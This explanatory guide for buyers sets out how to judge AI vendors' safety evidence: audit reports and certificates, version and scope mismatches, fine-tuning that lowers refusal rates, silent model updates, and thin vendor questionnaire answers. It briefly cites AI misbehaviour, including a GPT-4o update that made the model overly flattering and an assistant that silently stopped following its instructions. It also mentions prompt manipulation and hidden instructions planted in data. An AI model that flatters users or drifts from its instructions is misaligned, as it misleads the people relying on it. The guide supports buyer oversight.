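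Suppose a vendor has a rule that people lose access within a day of leaving the company. For a Type 1 report, the auditor checks that the rule and the means of enforcing it are suitable. For a Type 2 report, which typically covers three to twelve months according to Infosec Conferences, the auditor might also pick 25 people who left and check when each lost access. If two of them kept it for a week, the report lists an exception. The auditor can still give a clean opinion if the exceptions are minor overall, so a buyer who reads only the opinion could miss that two former employees were able to open the buyer's recordings.

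The system description shows what the audit did not cover. A vendor may exclude the controls of companies it depends on, such as its cloud host or the developer of its model. The description also lists controls that customers must operate themselves, and the auditor's conclusions assume that they do.

None of this reveals much about an AI system's quality. Even an audit of "processing integrity" could confirm that a scribe saves every note to the right patient's record without checking that the note names the right drug. Sensiba's *AI Accuracy* explains that SOC reports focus on IT controls and don't validate a model's logic or bias. Sensiba, an audit firm, sells a separate check of AI performance, so it has a reason to stress this gap, but AICPA is now also trying to narrow it.

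In October 2026, AICPA published draft SOC 2 criteria with new "points of focus" on AI, including model monitoring, prompt manipulation and the poisoning of training data. Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that the comment period runs to 15 January 2027 and that the criteria would apply to audits starting on or after 31 December 2027, although auditors could adopt them early. Most buyers therefore won't see them in a report before 2028. Points of focus guide auditors in applying the criteria but are not separate requirements. An auditor might confirm that a vendor monitors its model for errors without measuring how many the model makes.

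### ISO/IEC 42001 and who checks the certifier

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. The organisation sets its own objectives and decides which risks to accept. The standard sets no maximum error rate for any product. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes the certificate as showing that "the management system exists".

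ISO writes the standard but does not certify anyone. A certification body audits the vendor and issues the certificate. An accreditation body, such as ANAB in the United States or UKAS in Britain, assesses the certification body. ISO/IEC 42006 sets extra requirements for certification bodies that audit AI management systems, but ISO published it only in July 2025 (ISO, 2025). BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) links the need for specific competence criteria to the newness of the market. Without such criteria, an auditor who knew management systems well but had never worked with AI might accept a risk assessment that a specialist would reject.

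A certificate from an unaccredited body may still reflect honest work, but no accreditation body has checked the issuer. The buyer can look up the certification body in the accreditation body's public directory. An accredited certification body must also confirm, on request, whether a certificate is valid and what it covers.

Several well-known AI vendors hold the certificate. Anthropic and two sellers of customer-service software, Sierra and Zendesk, had already posted theirs in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry when the alliance launched its own AI scheme in October 2025. Anthropic's certificate covers how the company manages its own AI work, so a vendor that builds a product on Anthropic's models doesn't inherit it.

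### STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance is a nonprofit that promotes cloud security. Its STAR for AI scheme has two main levels, and a buyer needs to know which one a vendor has reached and how.

At Level 1, the vendor fills in a questionnaire about its AI security controls, and no outsider audits the answers. A vendor can add a "Valid-AI-ted" badge if software grades its answers highly enough. Security Today's *Cloud Security Alliance Brings AI-Assisted Auditing to Cloud Computing* (2025) describes the terms the alliance set when it introduced this grading for its general cloud questionnaire. Members could resubmit without limit and other companies up to ten times, and each company received its detailed scores privately. If the AI version works the same way, a badge may show mainly that the vendor learned which answers the software accepts.

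Level 2 adds an audit by a certification body. When the scheme opened in November 2025, a vendor needed both an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a graded questionnaire, and Cloud Security Alliance (2025) named Microsoft and Zendesk as the first to qualify. By October 2026, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR for AI Level 2 Certification* (2026), vendors could submit a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, for the older information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, or for both. Two vendors at Level 2 may therefore have passed quite different audits, and one may have no certified AI management system.

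### AIUC-1 and tests of the agent itself

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells certification and insurance. The AI vendor Fini explains in *What is the AIUC-1 standard* that AIUC-1 certifies the agent as a product, whereas the other schemes mainly assess an organisation.

An auditor reviews the agent's code, configuration and logs, and the agent is then tested with thousands of hostile prompts before it can get a certificate, according to Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation to audit under the scheme. The Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop the standard, says red-teaming is repeated every quarter.

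This is much closer to what a buyer of an AI agent needs to know, but a pass doesn't show the failure rate. The buyer should still ask for the number of attacks, the number that succeeded and the pass mark.

Some requirements are also open to interpretation. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists controls under which a company must "implement or document" guardrails against catastrophic misuse and cyberattacks. That wording may allow a vendor to describe the model developer's guardrails instead of building its own.

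AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors and runs the technical tests, and no outside accreditation body oversees it. The vendor picks its auditor and decides which agent to submit. AIUC responds to doubts about incentives by pointing to insurance. In Zeno.FM's podcast episode *AIUC-1*, AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani and a guest from the audit firm Schellman argue that insurance gives the tester something to lose if a certified agent causes damage. The argument is good if AIUC bears a real share of the losses and the vendor has bought the insurance, and a buyer can ask about both.

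Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported on 19 October that the two organisations had created a joint certification for AI systems and agents. It is still in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027. If licensed accountants sign the results, they will answer to a regulator that can revoke their licences, an outside check that AIUC alone doesn't offer.

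### Reading a scope statement

The scope statement specifies what the assessor examined, and it is often narrower than the announcement. The accounting firm KPMG announced that it was the first of the Big Four to have an AI capability certified under AIUC-1. The table breaks down, phrase by phrase, CFO Dive's description of what the certificate covers.

| Wording | What a buyer can conclude |
|---|---|
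| "aIQ Capture" | The certificate covers one named agent. KPMG's other AI tools are outside it. |
| "KPMG-developed" | KPMG built the agent. The phrase doesn't identify the underlying model or who trained it. |
| "used internally across KPMG" | The users are KPMG's own staff, so the certificate isn't evidence about an agent open to the public. |
| "conducts voice-based interviews" | The agent's job is to question colleagues about what they know. Giving tax advice, for example, would be a different job. |
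| "can be used in client delivery" | The agent's output may reach clients, but the certificate doesn't extend to the work that uses it. |

A client would still need to know the agent's version, the model behind it and the dates of the tests. Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG called the certificate "evidence of rigor" and said it didn't eliminate risk.

On an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the buyer should first check the legal name of the company, then whether the scope covers providing, developing or using AI. The standard is open to organisations that "provide, develop or use AI systems" (IEC, 2025). A scope that covers "the use of AI in customer support" concerns how the vendor answers its own customers, and could entirely exclude an AI product it sells. The certificate should also refer to a statement of applicability, which lists the controls the vendor has adopted and its reasons for leaving others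 out.

Registry entries need the same attention. The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR entry *Conversational AI* (2025) includes a self-assessment made on the general cloud questionnaire, so those answers are about cloud security despite the entry's name.

### Checking the issuer

A document with the right scope is still worthless if the assessor didn't do the work. In March 2026, an anonymous writer alleged that Delve, a start-up that helps companies prepare for audits, had produced fake evidence and written auditors' conclusions for audit firms that approved them without proper checks (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*).

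Delve denies this. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company says that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence was standard templates. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that three AI vendors, Lovable, 11x and Wispr Flow, announced that they were moving to other platforms. That shows they were worried about Delve, but it isn't evidence of problems with their own security.

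Accusations from one anonymous source are weak evidence on their own, but AICPA has described a similar problem without naming any company. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* warns of audits that breach professional standards by using identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients. Carl Mayes, an AICPA vice-president, said some firms were "leaning too heavily" on outside SOC platforms.

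Other accountants must review audit firms in AICPA's programme every three years. AICPA has now told these reviewers that reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough. Where they see warning signs, they may compare about five files from different partners, because a copied report can look convincing on its own.

Large buyers can do the same, because they often hold reports on several vendors from one auditor. If the reports on a five-person start-up and a 2,000-person company have the same control descriptions and sample sizes, and neither lists any exceptions, the buyer should ask the auditor how it tailored its tests. A buyer with only one report can check that the audit firm has a licence and ask for its latest peer review. It can also ask how long the audit took and whether the company that prepared the evidence recommended the auditor.

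### Whether a good process is evidence of safety

For most buyers, certificates are the cheapest outside check available. One audit serves all of a vendor's customers, and common criteria make vendors easier to compare than sales presentations do. Auditors also usually return every year, while many safety tests happen only once. An accounting firm that signs a false opinion can face a lawsuit or lose its licence. However, IANS Research warns that liability for a flawed certification may fall on the companies that relied on it.

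Critics object that most certificates attest to a process, and a company can follow its process and still sell a poor product. An AI scribe vendor could assess the risk of wrong drug names, decide that an error in 3% of notes is acceptable, record the decision and review it every year. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might find nothing to correct, even though a hospital would consider that error rate far too high.

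The objection is correct about what the certificate proves, but a working process is still relevant evidence, particularly for a product that changes often. A test of version 4.2 is weak evidence about version 4.3, which may be released a month later. If an auditor has confirmed that the vendor retested its scribe before each of its last eight releases, the buyer has some reason to expect a test before the ninth. That expectation is useful only if the tests would detect the failure the buyer is worried about.

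ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess how its AI systems could affect people, so a certified vendor should have an assessment for every system in scope, and the buyer can ask to see it. If the assessment for a system that drafts medical notes includes a measured rate of wrong drug names and a limit on that rate, the buyer can judge whether the limit is low enough. If it includes only a statement that doctors will review the notes, the certificate provides very little assurance about that risk.

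### A valid certificate for a different product

Suppose a company has sold appointment software to clinics for ten years and launched an AI scribe in September. When asked whether the scribe is safe, the company sends a Type 2 report for the year to June, with a clean opinion and no exceptions, and an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its use of AI in customer support. Both documents are genuine, but neither covers the scribe, which launched after the report period and is outside the certificate's scope.

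The company may not be hiding anything. A Type 2 report needs a record of controls in operation, so a report whose period ended in June could not have included a product launched in September. If the scribe runs on the same servers under the same access rules, the report is still reasonable evidence about who can open the recordings. It is not evidence about the accuracy of the notes, and if the scribe sends audio to a transcription company that the appointment software never used, the audit did not cover that step.

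The clinic should ask the vendor to state in writing which of the audited controls apply to the scribe and when the auditor will include the scribe in the audit. To judge accuracy, the clinic needs test results from consultations like its own. A competitor with no certificates but much better results on such a test would be the better choice for getting drug names right, though the clinic would have to check for itself how well that competitor protects recordings.

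## Whether the assurance applies to the product being bought

A certificate with the wrong scope is fairly easy to spot because it comes with a scope statement. Test results can mislead more easily because the tested system and the product may share a model name but differ in other ways. The product runs a particular version of the model on particular servers, with instructions, filters, tools and data that the vendor has added. Changing any of these can alter how the product behaves, so a sound test of the model may be weak evidence about the product.

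AISI's December 2026 hacking tests differed from ordinary use. AISI ran them with the models' cyber safeguards off, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. To find out whether someone could break into its network with the public version, a company would need a test with the safeguards on and its own defenders at work.

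### A different version

Some model names, such as "GPT-5", refer to a whole product line. OpenAI also offers dated snapshots (fixed copies of a model) with names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The GPT-5 system card gives safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't specify which snapshots produced them.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined whether nine companies that sell access to their own models linked their safety results to the version customers use. Seven published numerical safety results, but only Anthropic named a fixed version that customers could use. Some of Anthropic's scores for dangerous abilities were still the highest from several internal versions, which is a cautious way to estimate danger but doesn't describe the version on sale. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the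 safety report.

One researcher scored the companies from public information, and a second checked the evidence. A company may be able to tell a customer more in private than it has published. The buyer should ask the vendor for the full version name in the test report and the one in its current settings. If the two names differ, the vendor should rerun the tests that matter most to the buyer.

### A fine-tuned copy

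Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the new training data is harmless. Training a model to be helpful in one field rewards it for answering, which can make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

*SafeTune* (2026) describes a clinical assistant built by training a small Llama model on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its score on a medical benchmark barely changed, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. A vendor that checked only the medical score would have missed the drop in refusals. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, researchers trained several models on 5,000 pairs of booking-support messages, and the average rate of strong refusals fell from 42.6% to single digits.

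Other studies found less consistent effects. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* covers 100 models, which often improved on some safety tests while getting worse on others. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning, although one model family consistently improved. A buyer therefore can't assume that a fine-tuned copy is safer or more dangerous than the original.

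The vendor may not know whether its safety assurance still applies to a fine-tuned model. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, think most well-meaning developers probably don't realize that their fine-tuned models have become less safe. The best evidence is a comparison of the original model and the fine-tuned one on the same safety tests with the same settings. Someone should also read a sample of the answers, because *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) warns that automated safety judgments become unreliable when fine-tuning makes a model's answers incoherent.

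### Changed instructions

Most products give the model standing instructions (a system prompt) before the user types anything. Changing a few sentences of this prompt can alter the product's behaviour while the model stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with modified instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

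A vendor should be able to show test results with its current instructions and a dated record of who approved each change to those instructions. If it keeps the wording secret, it can still let the buyer test the finished product.

### Added tools and data

Suppose a vendor updates its AI scribe so that it can send prescriptions to a pharmacy. Even if the scribe confuses drug names no more often than before, a mistake can now reach the pharmacy before the doctor notices it. Accuracy tests on draft notes would not measure that risk.

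Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can refuse harmful requests in a chat window and still enable harm as part of an agent that uses several tools over a long task. Any new data source could also contain an attacker's hidden instructions. The buyer needs a test of the whole product, with the permissions and kinds of documents it will have in use. The buyer should also get a list of every action the product can take, showing which ones need a person's approval.

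### Another cloud host

Many vendors access a model through a cloud company instead of its developer, and the same model can behave differently through the cloud service. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own service does not. Such filters may make a product safer or block legitimate requests.

Hosts may also compress a model to run it more cheaply. Of the seven hosts in the study, only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it ran each model. Retirement dates also differ. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock planned to keep it for another 143 days. The vendor should therefore run its tests through the host that will serve the buyer, and get the host's filter settings, precision and retirement date in writing.

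### Safeguards switched on or off

Two customers can get different protection from the same model. OpenAI says its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests for hacking, and that it refuses a broader range of risky requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. Developers may also give particular customers a version with fewer restrictions, for purposes such as security research.

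A vendor that reports a refusal rate should describe the account tested as well as the model. The buyer should ask which safeguards are active in its own account and who can turn them off. A short test from that account would confirm that the safeguards work.

### A new language or group of users

A model that seems safe in general may be unsafe in a specialised job. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested models on 1,100 high-risk medical questions and found that good general behaviour did not reliably carry over to them. Common weak areas for general-purpose models included toxicology and drug misuse. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, includes a model whose safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 after medical fine-tuning. An English test of the original model would not have covered its behaviour in Japanese or the effects of the fine-tuning.

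Results can also vary with the patient. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested a medically fine-tuned model and the original model on 40 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's demographics. The fine-tuned model gave biased judgments in 13 pairs, compared with 6 for the original. With so few pairs, the difference could be due to chance, but even 6 biased judgments would give a hospital reason to investigate.

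The vendor should report results separately for each language and group that the buyer serves, with enough cases in each. Suppose a scribe made no errors in 300 test consultations, of which 15 were in French. If the French error rate were 18%, the scribe would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 15 right:

0.82^15 ≈ 0.05

The overall result looks excellent, but the test can't rule out an error rate of almost one in five for French-speaking patients.

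### From one model to a whole company

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion reached by judging the whole from one part. An auditor can be right about the model it examined and still give a misleading impression of the company that made it.

They describe four ways this can happen. An auditor may examine a company's well-controlled main product and miss a riskier model that the company uses internally or has customised for one client. The auditor may test a set-up that the company later changes, perhaps by relaxing a filter. It may find each component safe but never test them together. Or it may confirm that the public service is secure even though thieves could steal the model from a poorly protected research server.

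The same error can make a product look more dangerous than it is. A model with worrying abilities may pose little risk in a product that gives it no tools and filters all its output, so a bad result for the model alone doesn't show that the product is unsafe.

To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the company as a whole. A buyer also needs evidence about the specific product, because a company can manage its overall risks carefully and still sell a scribe that performs badly in French. Their other remedy, which is useful for any purchase, is for each audit finding to list its assumptions and expire automatically when an important one no longer holds.

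### What a vendor can pass on

A vendor that builds on another company's model knows its own part of the product well, but often knows little more about the model than the public does. It can pass on the developer's safety reports but usually can't confirm them.

The vendor has to test whatever it changed, and then the finished product, but it should first check that the developer's terms allow this. According to Abraham and Bucknall, six of the nine developers have terms that either restrict benchmarking or ban competing uses in language broad enough to discourage benchmarking. A vendor that tests its own product for its own customers may be well within those terms, but if the terms are unclear, it should get the developer's written permission.

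The table assigns some common safety claims to the party that should support them.

| Safety claim | Who should support it | Evidence to expect |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives little help to someone making a weapon | Developer | Results for the exact version, and who checked them |
| The model still refuses harmful requests after fine-tuning | Vendor | The same tests on the original and the copy |
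| The product takes no risky action without approval | Vendor | A test of the finished product with its real permissions |
| Recordings stay in the agreed country | Vendor | The host's settings and an outside audit that covers them |
| The notes name the right drugs for our patients | Vendor first, then buyer | The vendor's results by group, and a trial on the buyer's own cases |
| Staff catch the product's mistakes | Buyer | A trial with planted errors |

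If the vendor also developed the model, it has to support the developer's claims too. The buyer can hire help with its own rows, but nobody else knows its patients and staff well enough to do that work without the buyer's involvement.

### Silent updates

Every part of a product can change after purchase. A silent update is a change that materially affects the behaviour of a system in use but is not publicly disclosed. It differs from a silent revision, which changes a written commitment.

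Customers can miss a change when the name they use always points to the latest model. Over nineteen months, the model behind the Chinese developer DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" went through ten releases while the name stayed the same. DeepSeek listed the releases in its public notes, but a customer that watched only the name would have missed them.

Chauvin and colleagues found a cheap way to detect unannounced changes. Before a model writes a word or part of a word, it calculates a probability for each option. The researchers sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (addresses where customers reach a hosted model) and recorded the probabilities for the start of the reply. These probabilities vary slightly from hour to hour, so they counted a change only when the averages moved far beyond their usual range.

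Just over four months of monitoring detected 37 suspected changes, slightly less than one per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and none were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The method doesn't reveal what changed, and some changes may have been new server software with no effect on safety. Two hosts, Lambda and Nebius, said they could not share details. The method also works only where the host reveals the probabilities, which 23% of the working endpoints on a large model marketplace did. At those endpoints it would cost about 14 cents a year, so a vendor can't reasonably call it too expensive.

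One widely cited example of silent change is good evidence that a newer version can do worse on a task, but not that OpenAI secretly changed a fixed version. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% in three months of 2023 "without any version change". But Chauvin and colleagues note that the underlying study compared two explicitly different versions.

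### The case for fixed versions

The simplest protection is for the vendor to use a snapshot, a fixed version of the model. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) recommends that programmers write "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", for example, instead of "gpt-4o", which can refer to different versions over time. With a snapshot, the buyer's test results stay relevant for longer, and the vendor can choose when to update.

A fixed version may, however, lack protection against newly discovered jailbreaks, and its developer will eventually retire it. A dated name also doesn't guarantee that the filters and servers around the model stay the same. The host Replicate offers a stronger guarantee by giving each version an identifier calculated from its contents, so any change to the contents changes the identifier.

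For most buyers, the best arrangement is a fixed version with tests before each update. Notice of updates belongs in the contract. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on a permanent set of requests, to compare versions, and on a fresh set, to find new problems. It measures the difference between two versions like this:

drift = requests with a different outcome ÷ all requests in the set

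An outcome here is a type of response, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. Suppose the old version refused 100 of 500 requests, and the new version answers 8 of those but refuses 7 that the old one answered. The refusal rate only falls from 20% to 19.8%, but 15 of the 500 outcomes have changed, a drift of 3%, and someone should read all 15 cases. Drift would not detect an AI scribe that used to write the right drug and now writes the wrong one, because both count as answers, so the vendor has to score accuracy as well.

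Proposals differ on how strictly to treat an update. *Test Before You Deploy* suggests automatic checks that block an update if it fails a safety or performance standard. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an AI agent whenever the provider releases a new model version, until the agent passes its tests again. It allows no exceptions for higher-risk agents. Suspension seems sensible for a system that can send prescriptions, but excessive for one that summarises meetings.

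Tests run before updates can't catch a change that the vendor doesn't know about. *AI Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant told to recommend non-stop flights first. After an unannounced model update, it sometimes ignores the instruction, and because no error message appears, the problem goes unnoticed for weeks. The vendor should therefore keep running the permanent set of requests between updates.

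### Open-weight models with no vendor

Suppose a hospital's IT department downloads a free medical model from a public website and runs it on the hospital's own computers. An anonymous user made it by fine-tuning a well-known company's open-weight model. The hospital may have no one to question, because it didn't buy the model from a vendor.

The original developer's safety report is only a starting point. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a standard warning that a model's safety properties apply only to the release tested, and that anyone who fine-tunes it must provide new evaluations. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) calls it a supply-chain risk to reuse fine-tuned copies without repeating the original safety work.

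By running the model itself, the hospital takes on the vendor's duties as well as its own. It has to add filters, control access, watch for misuse and decide when to stop using the model. It also can't rely on the developer's built-in protections. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists several developers that released full model weights without safeguards designed to resist tampering. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that safeguards on open-weight models are easy to bypass because nobody controls access.

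That last problem matters less to the hospital than it may seem, because a criminal can download a copy and remove its safeguards whether or not the hospital uses the model. The hospital is responsible for its own copy, and it can decide who uses it and what it is connected to.

Open weights also solve some problems buyers have with hosted models. The downloaded file doesn't change unless the hospital replaces it, and the hospital can record a digital fingerprint to prove it is still running the version it tested. The hospital can also run as many tests as it likes, subject to the licence. It loses much of this control if it rents the same model from a cloud host. Most of the suspected changes in the study by Chauvin and colleagues occurred on cloud hosts.

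The hospital should first trace the copy back to its original and run the same medical and safety tests on both. If the fine-tuned copy is no better at the hospital's task, the original is the safer choice because more is known about it. If the hospital can't trace the copy, it shouldn't use that copy with patients. It also needs a named person who follows reports of new weaknesses and has the authority to switch the model off. This work costs money even though the download is free, so a small hospital may do better to pay a vendor that runs an open-weight model and can answer questions about it.

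### Scope questions to ask

The vendor should answer these questions for the product as the buyer will use it. An organisation that downloads and runs a model itself should put them to its own technical staff.

- Is the version you tested the one we will use? Ask for both names in full, including any date.
- What have you changed since the test? The answer should cover training, instructions, filters, tools and data.
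- Did you test the finished product or only the model inside it?
- Who hosts the model, and does the host add filters or compress it?
- Will the safeguards that were on during the test also be on in our account?
- How many test cases involved our languages, our kinds of users and our tasks? Ask for the failures in each group.
- Which results came from the model's developer, and which of them have you repeated?
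- Is our model version fixed, and when will its developer or host retire it?
- Which tests do you repeat before an update, and what result would make you reject it?
- How would you notice a change that your supplier didn't announce?
- Can we test the product ourselves, and do the developer's terms allow it?
- If the model is open-weight, who made this copy, and from which original?
- What change would make this evidence out of date? A vendor that has thought about scope should be able to name several.

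## How vendors answer, and how much an answer should count

A buyer that asks a vendor about safety still has to decide how much to believe the answers. Researchers have collected such answers from companies that sell to city governments and from the largest AI developers. Companies in both groups often gave relevant answers but left out the information needed to judge them.

### What vendors wrote on 39 forms

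The best evidence about ordinary vendors comes from the AI FactSheet. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, wrote the form's 23 open-ended questions for agencies to ask AI vendors before buying. More than 300 public bodies have used it. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 forms that vendors had submitted by October 2025 and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

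Two of the researchers scored each form on several topics from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (specific information), using a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group. Vendors did best at describing what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 forms scoring 3.

On training data, 22 forms got the lowest mark. One vendor wrote that its data was "collected with proprietary methods", and another that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Ten forms got the middle mark, usually because the vendor named a type of data, such as old project files from city permit departments, without saying which cities they came from.

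The answers on performance were weaker still. Twenty-one forms contained no results at all, although 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy. No form received the top mark, which required the method, the results, who ran the test and when the vendor would repeat it. No vendor reported a result on a public dataset, so an agency could not use the figures to compare two products.

Two forms for office chatbots show how much a single number can add to a vendor's answer. One vendor wrote that its system "demonstrates high accuracy based on internal validation tests". The other reported that 79.5% of its chatbot's answers were correct and addressed the question, against a target of 90%. The second vendor didn't describe its test, so nobody outside the company could check the figure. But an agency would at least learn that about one answer in five was incorrect or didn't address the question,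 and that the chatbot had missed the vendor's own target.

These vendors had chosen to take part in a scheme for responsible AI, so they were probably more willing to disclose information than most. But the coalition might publish their answers, so they might have told a customer more in private. The researchers also had to adapt a scoring scale not designed for this form. They judged whether a form contained enough to support its claims, but did not assess whether the claims were true.

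### Why the answers were thin

Some vendors were protecting themselves from competitors. One said it would leave out its methods because "that's our edge". Public-records laws add to this worry because they let people request documents that companies send to government bodies. "Everything's FOIAed", another vendor said, referring to the US Freedom of Information Act.

Other vendors didn't have the information. Many had built their product on another company's model and couldn't find out what was in its training data. Several suggested adding standard entries for the most common models, since "everyone is using GPT".

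Vendors also completed the form to advertise their products, since the coalition keeps completed forms in a searchable registry. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product, and another wrote that its system would "revolutionize government operations". Some buyers encouraged this. A finance specialist in one city said, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to know how the product would solve the problem. Agencies also acknowledged that they might not have the expertise to interpret a detailed technical answer, so vendors could not expect much credit for writing one.

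Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that agencies should not rely on the form for a rigorous technical evaluation, and that the coalition should not base a quality certificate on it alone. They see the form as the start of a dialogue. For example, one vendor wrote that it managed bias through mandatory human review. An agency could then ask who the reviewers are, what they look at and how often they change the result. The researchers also expect agencies to need independent audits, pilots or tests of their own.

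A privacy specialist at one agency described a vendor that gave an honest but imperfect answer because it knew the question "wasn't a 'gotcha'". A buyer that marks down every admitted weakness will probably hear fewer admissions. But there is less evidence for this view of the form than for the gaps, because the researchers didn't measure whether follow-up questions led to better answers.

### What frontier developers told a survey

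The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, surveys the largest AI developers and publishes their answers. A panel of experts considers the answers when it grades the companies, so the companies have a reason to present themselves well. Companies may skip any of the 34 questions.

Five of nine companies answered the survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had answered both surveys in 2025.

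The Future of Life Institute asked Z.ai whether an independent organisation had tested the company's best model before release. In July 2025, Z.ai ticked "Yes", but it began its explanation with "We intend to share our model" and declined to name the testers. In the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, Z.ai again answered yes, named the Chinese research academy CAICT as a tester, and said evaluators could publish without Z.ai's approval. It answered no to the same question in July 2026.

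These answers may concern different models, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. But the first "Yes" described a plan, and a buyer who only counted "Yes" answers would have given it the same credit as OpenAI's "Yes" in the same survey, even though OpenAI named the testers and the risks each had examined.

OpenAI's answers in 2026 show why follow-up questions matter even when a company is open. The survey asked about testers with no financial or governance ties to the company. OpenAI answered yes for GPT-5.5 and named eight organisations. Asked next about their independence, it listed only three as having no financial ties: the US and UK government institutes and METR. It had also said that METR did not directly evaluate GPT-5.5, partly because METR lacked the capacity. A reader had to combine the two answers to see that, by OpenAI's own account, only the two government institutes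 had both tested the model and had no financial ties to the company.

When asked whether it had released the same version of its model that went through the final safety tests, Google DeepMind ticked the option saying that it had changed the model afterwards and described all further changes in the documentation. Its written explanation was more accurate. It said that the changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro were very minor and that the model card summary did not mention them, and it referred instead to a fuller report on an earlier model, Gemini 3.0 Pro.

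Z.ai ticked all five of the listed emergency measures, including a round-the-clock duty roster and a tested ability to return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, but gave no details. OpenAI described its procedures in its own words and gave an example from 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering. That example is better evidence than five ticks because people outside the company could see it happen.

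Admissions can be more informative than reassurances, because a company trying to improve its grade would have no reason to invent them. OpenAI said in 2026 that outsiders finished testing its model only after the model was in wide use inside the company. It also said it had no written policy requiring it to notify an outside authority if a model exceeded its limit for unacceptable risk.

Repeating the survey also helps show whether vendors kept their promises. In December 2025, Anthropic's whistleblowing policy was private, but the company expected to share more soon. By July 2026 it had published a policy for employees who report breaches of its safety framework. Z.ai declined to answer the whistleblowing questions in December, and in July it ticked "No changes since last year".

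### What developers publish

A buyer can also compare a vendor's answers with what other companies publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on whether they disclosed 100 pieces of information about their models and practices. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each got 14. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*.

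Some of that fall probably comes from stricter scoring, because the researchers changed the indicators and raised the standard for several. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%.

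Developers were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models after release. They usually published test results, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a high score could partly reflect answers that were already in the training data. Even when the small vendors on the GovAI forms had results, they seldom explained how they got them.

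The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Business customers may have pressed them for information, or these companies may have fewer secrets that rivals want. A buyer can cite IBM's score when a vendor insists that no company discloses such things. The score measures openness, though, and doesn't show that IBM's models are safer than anyone else's.

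### Weak answers and how to test them

The table lists five kinds of answer that can sound complete without supporting a safety claim. The examples come from the forms and interviews that Kuehnert and colleagues analysed.

| Weak answer | Example | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| A process in place of a result | People review the system's output for bias | How many outputs did reviewers check last month, how many did they change, and how many planted errors did they miss? |
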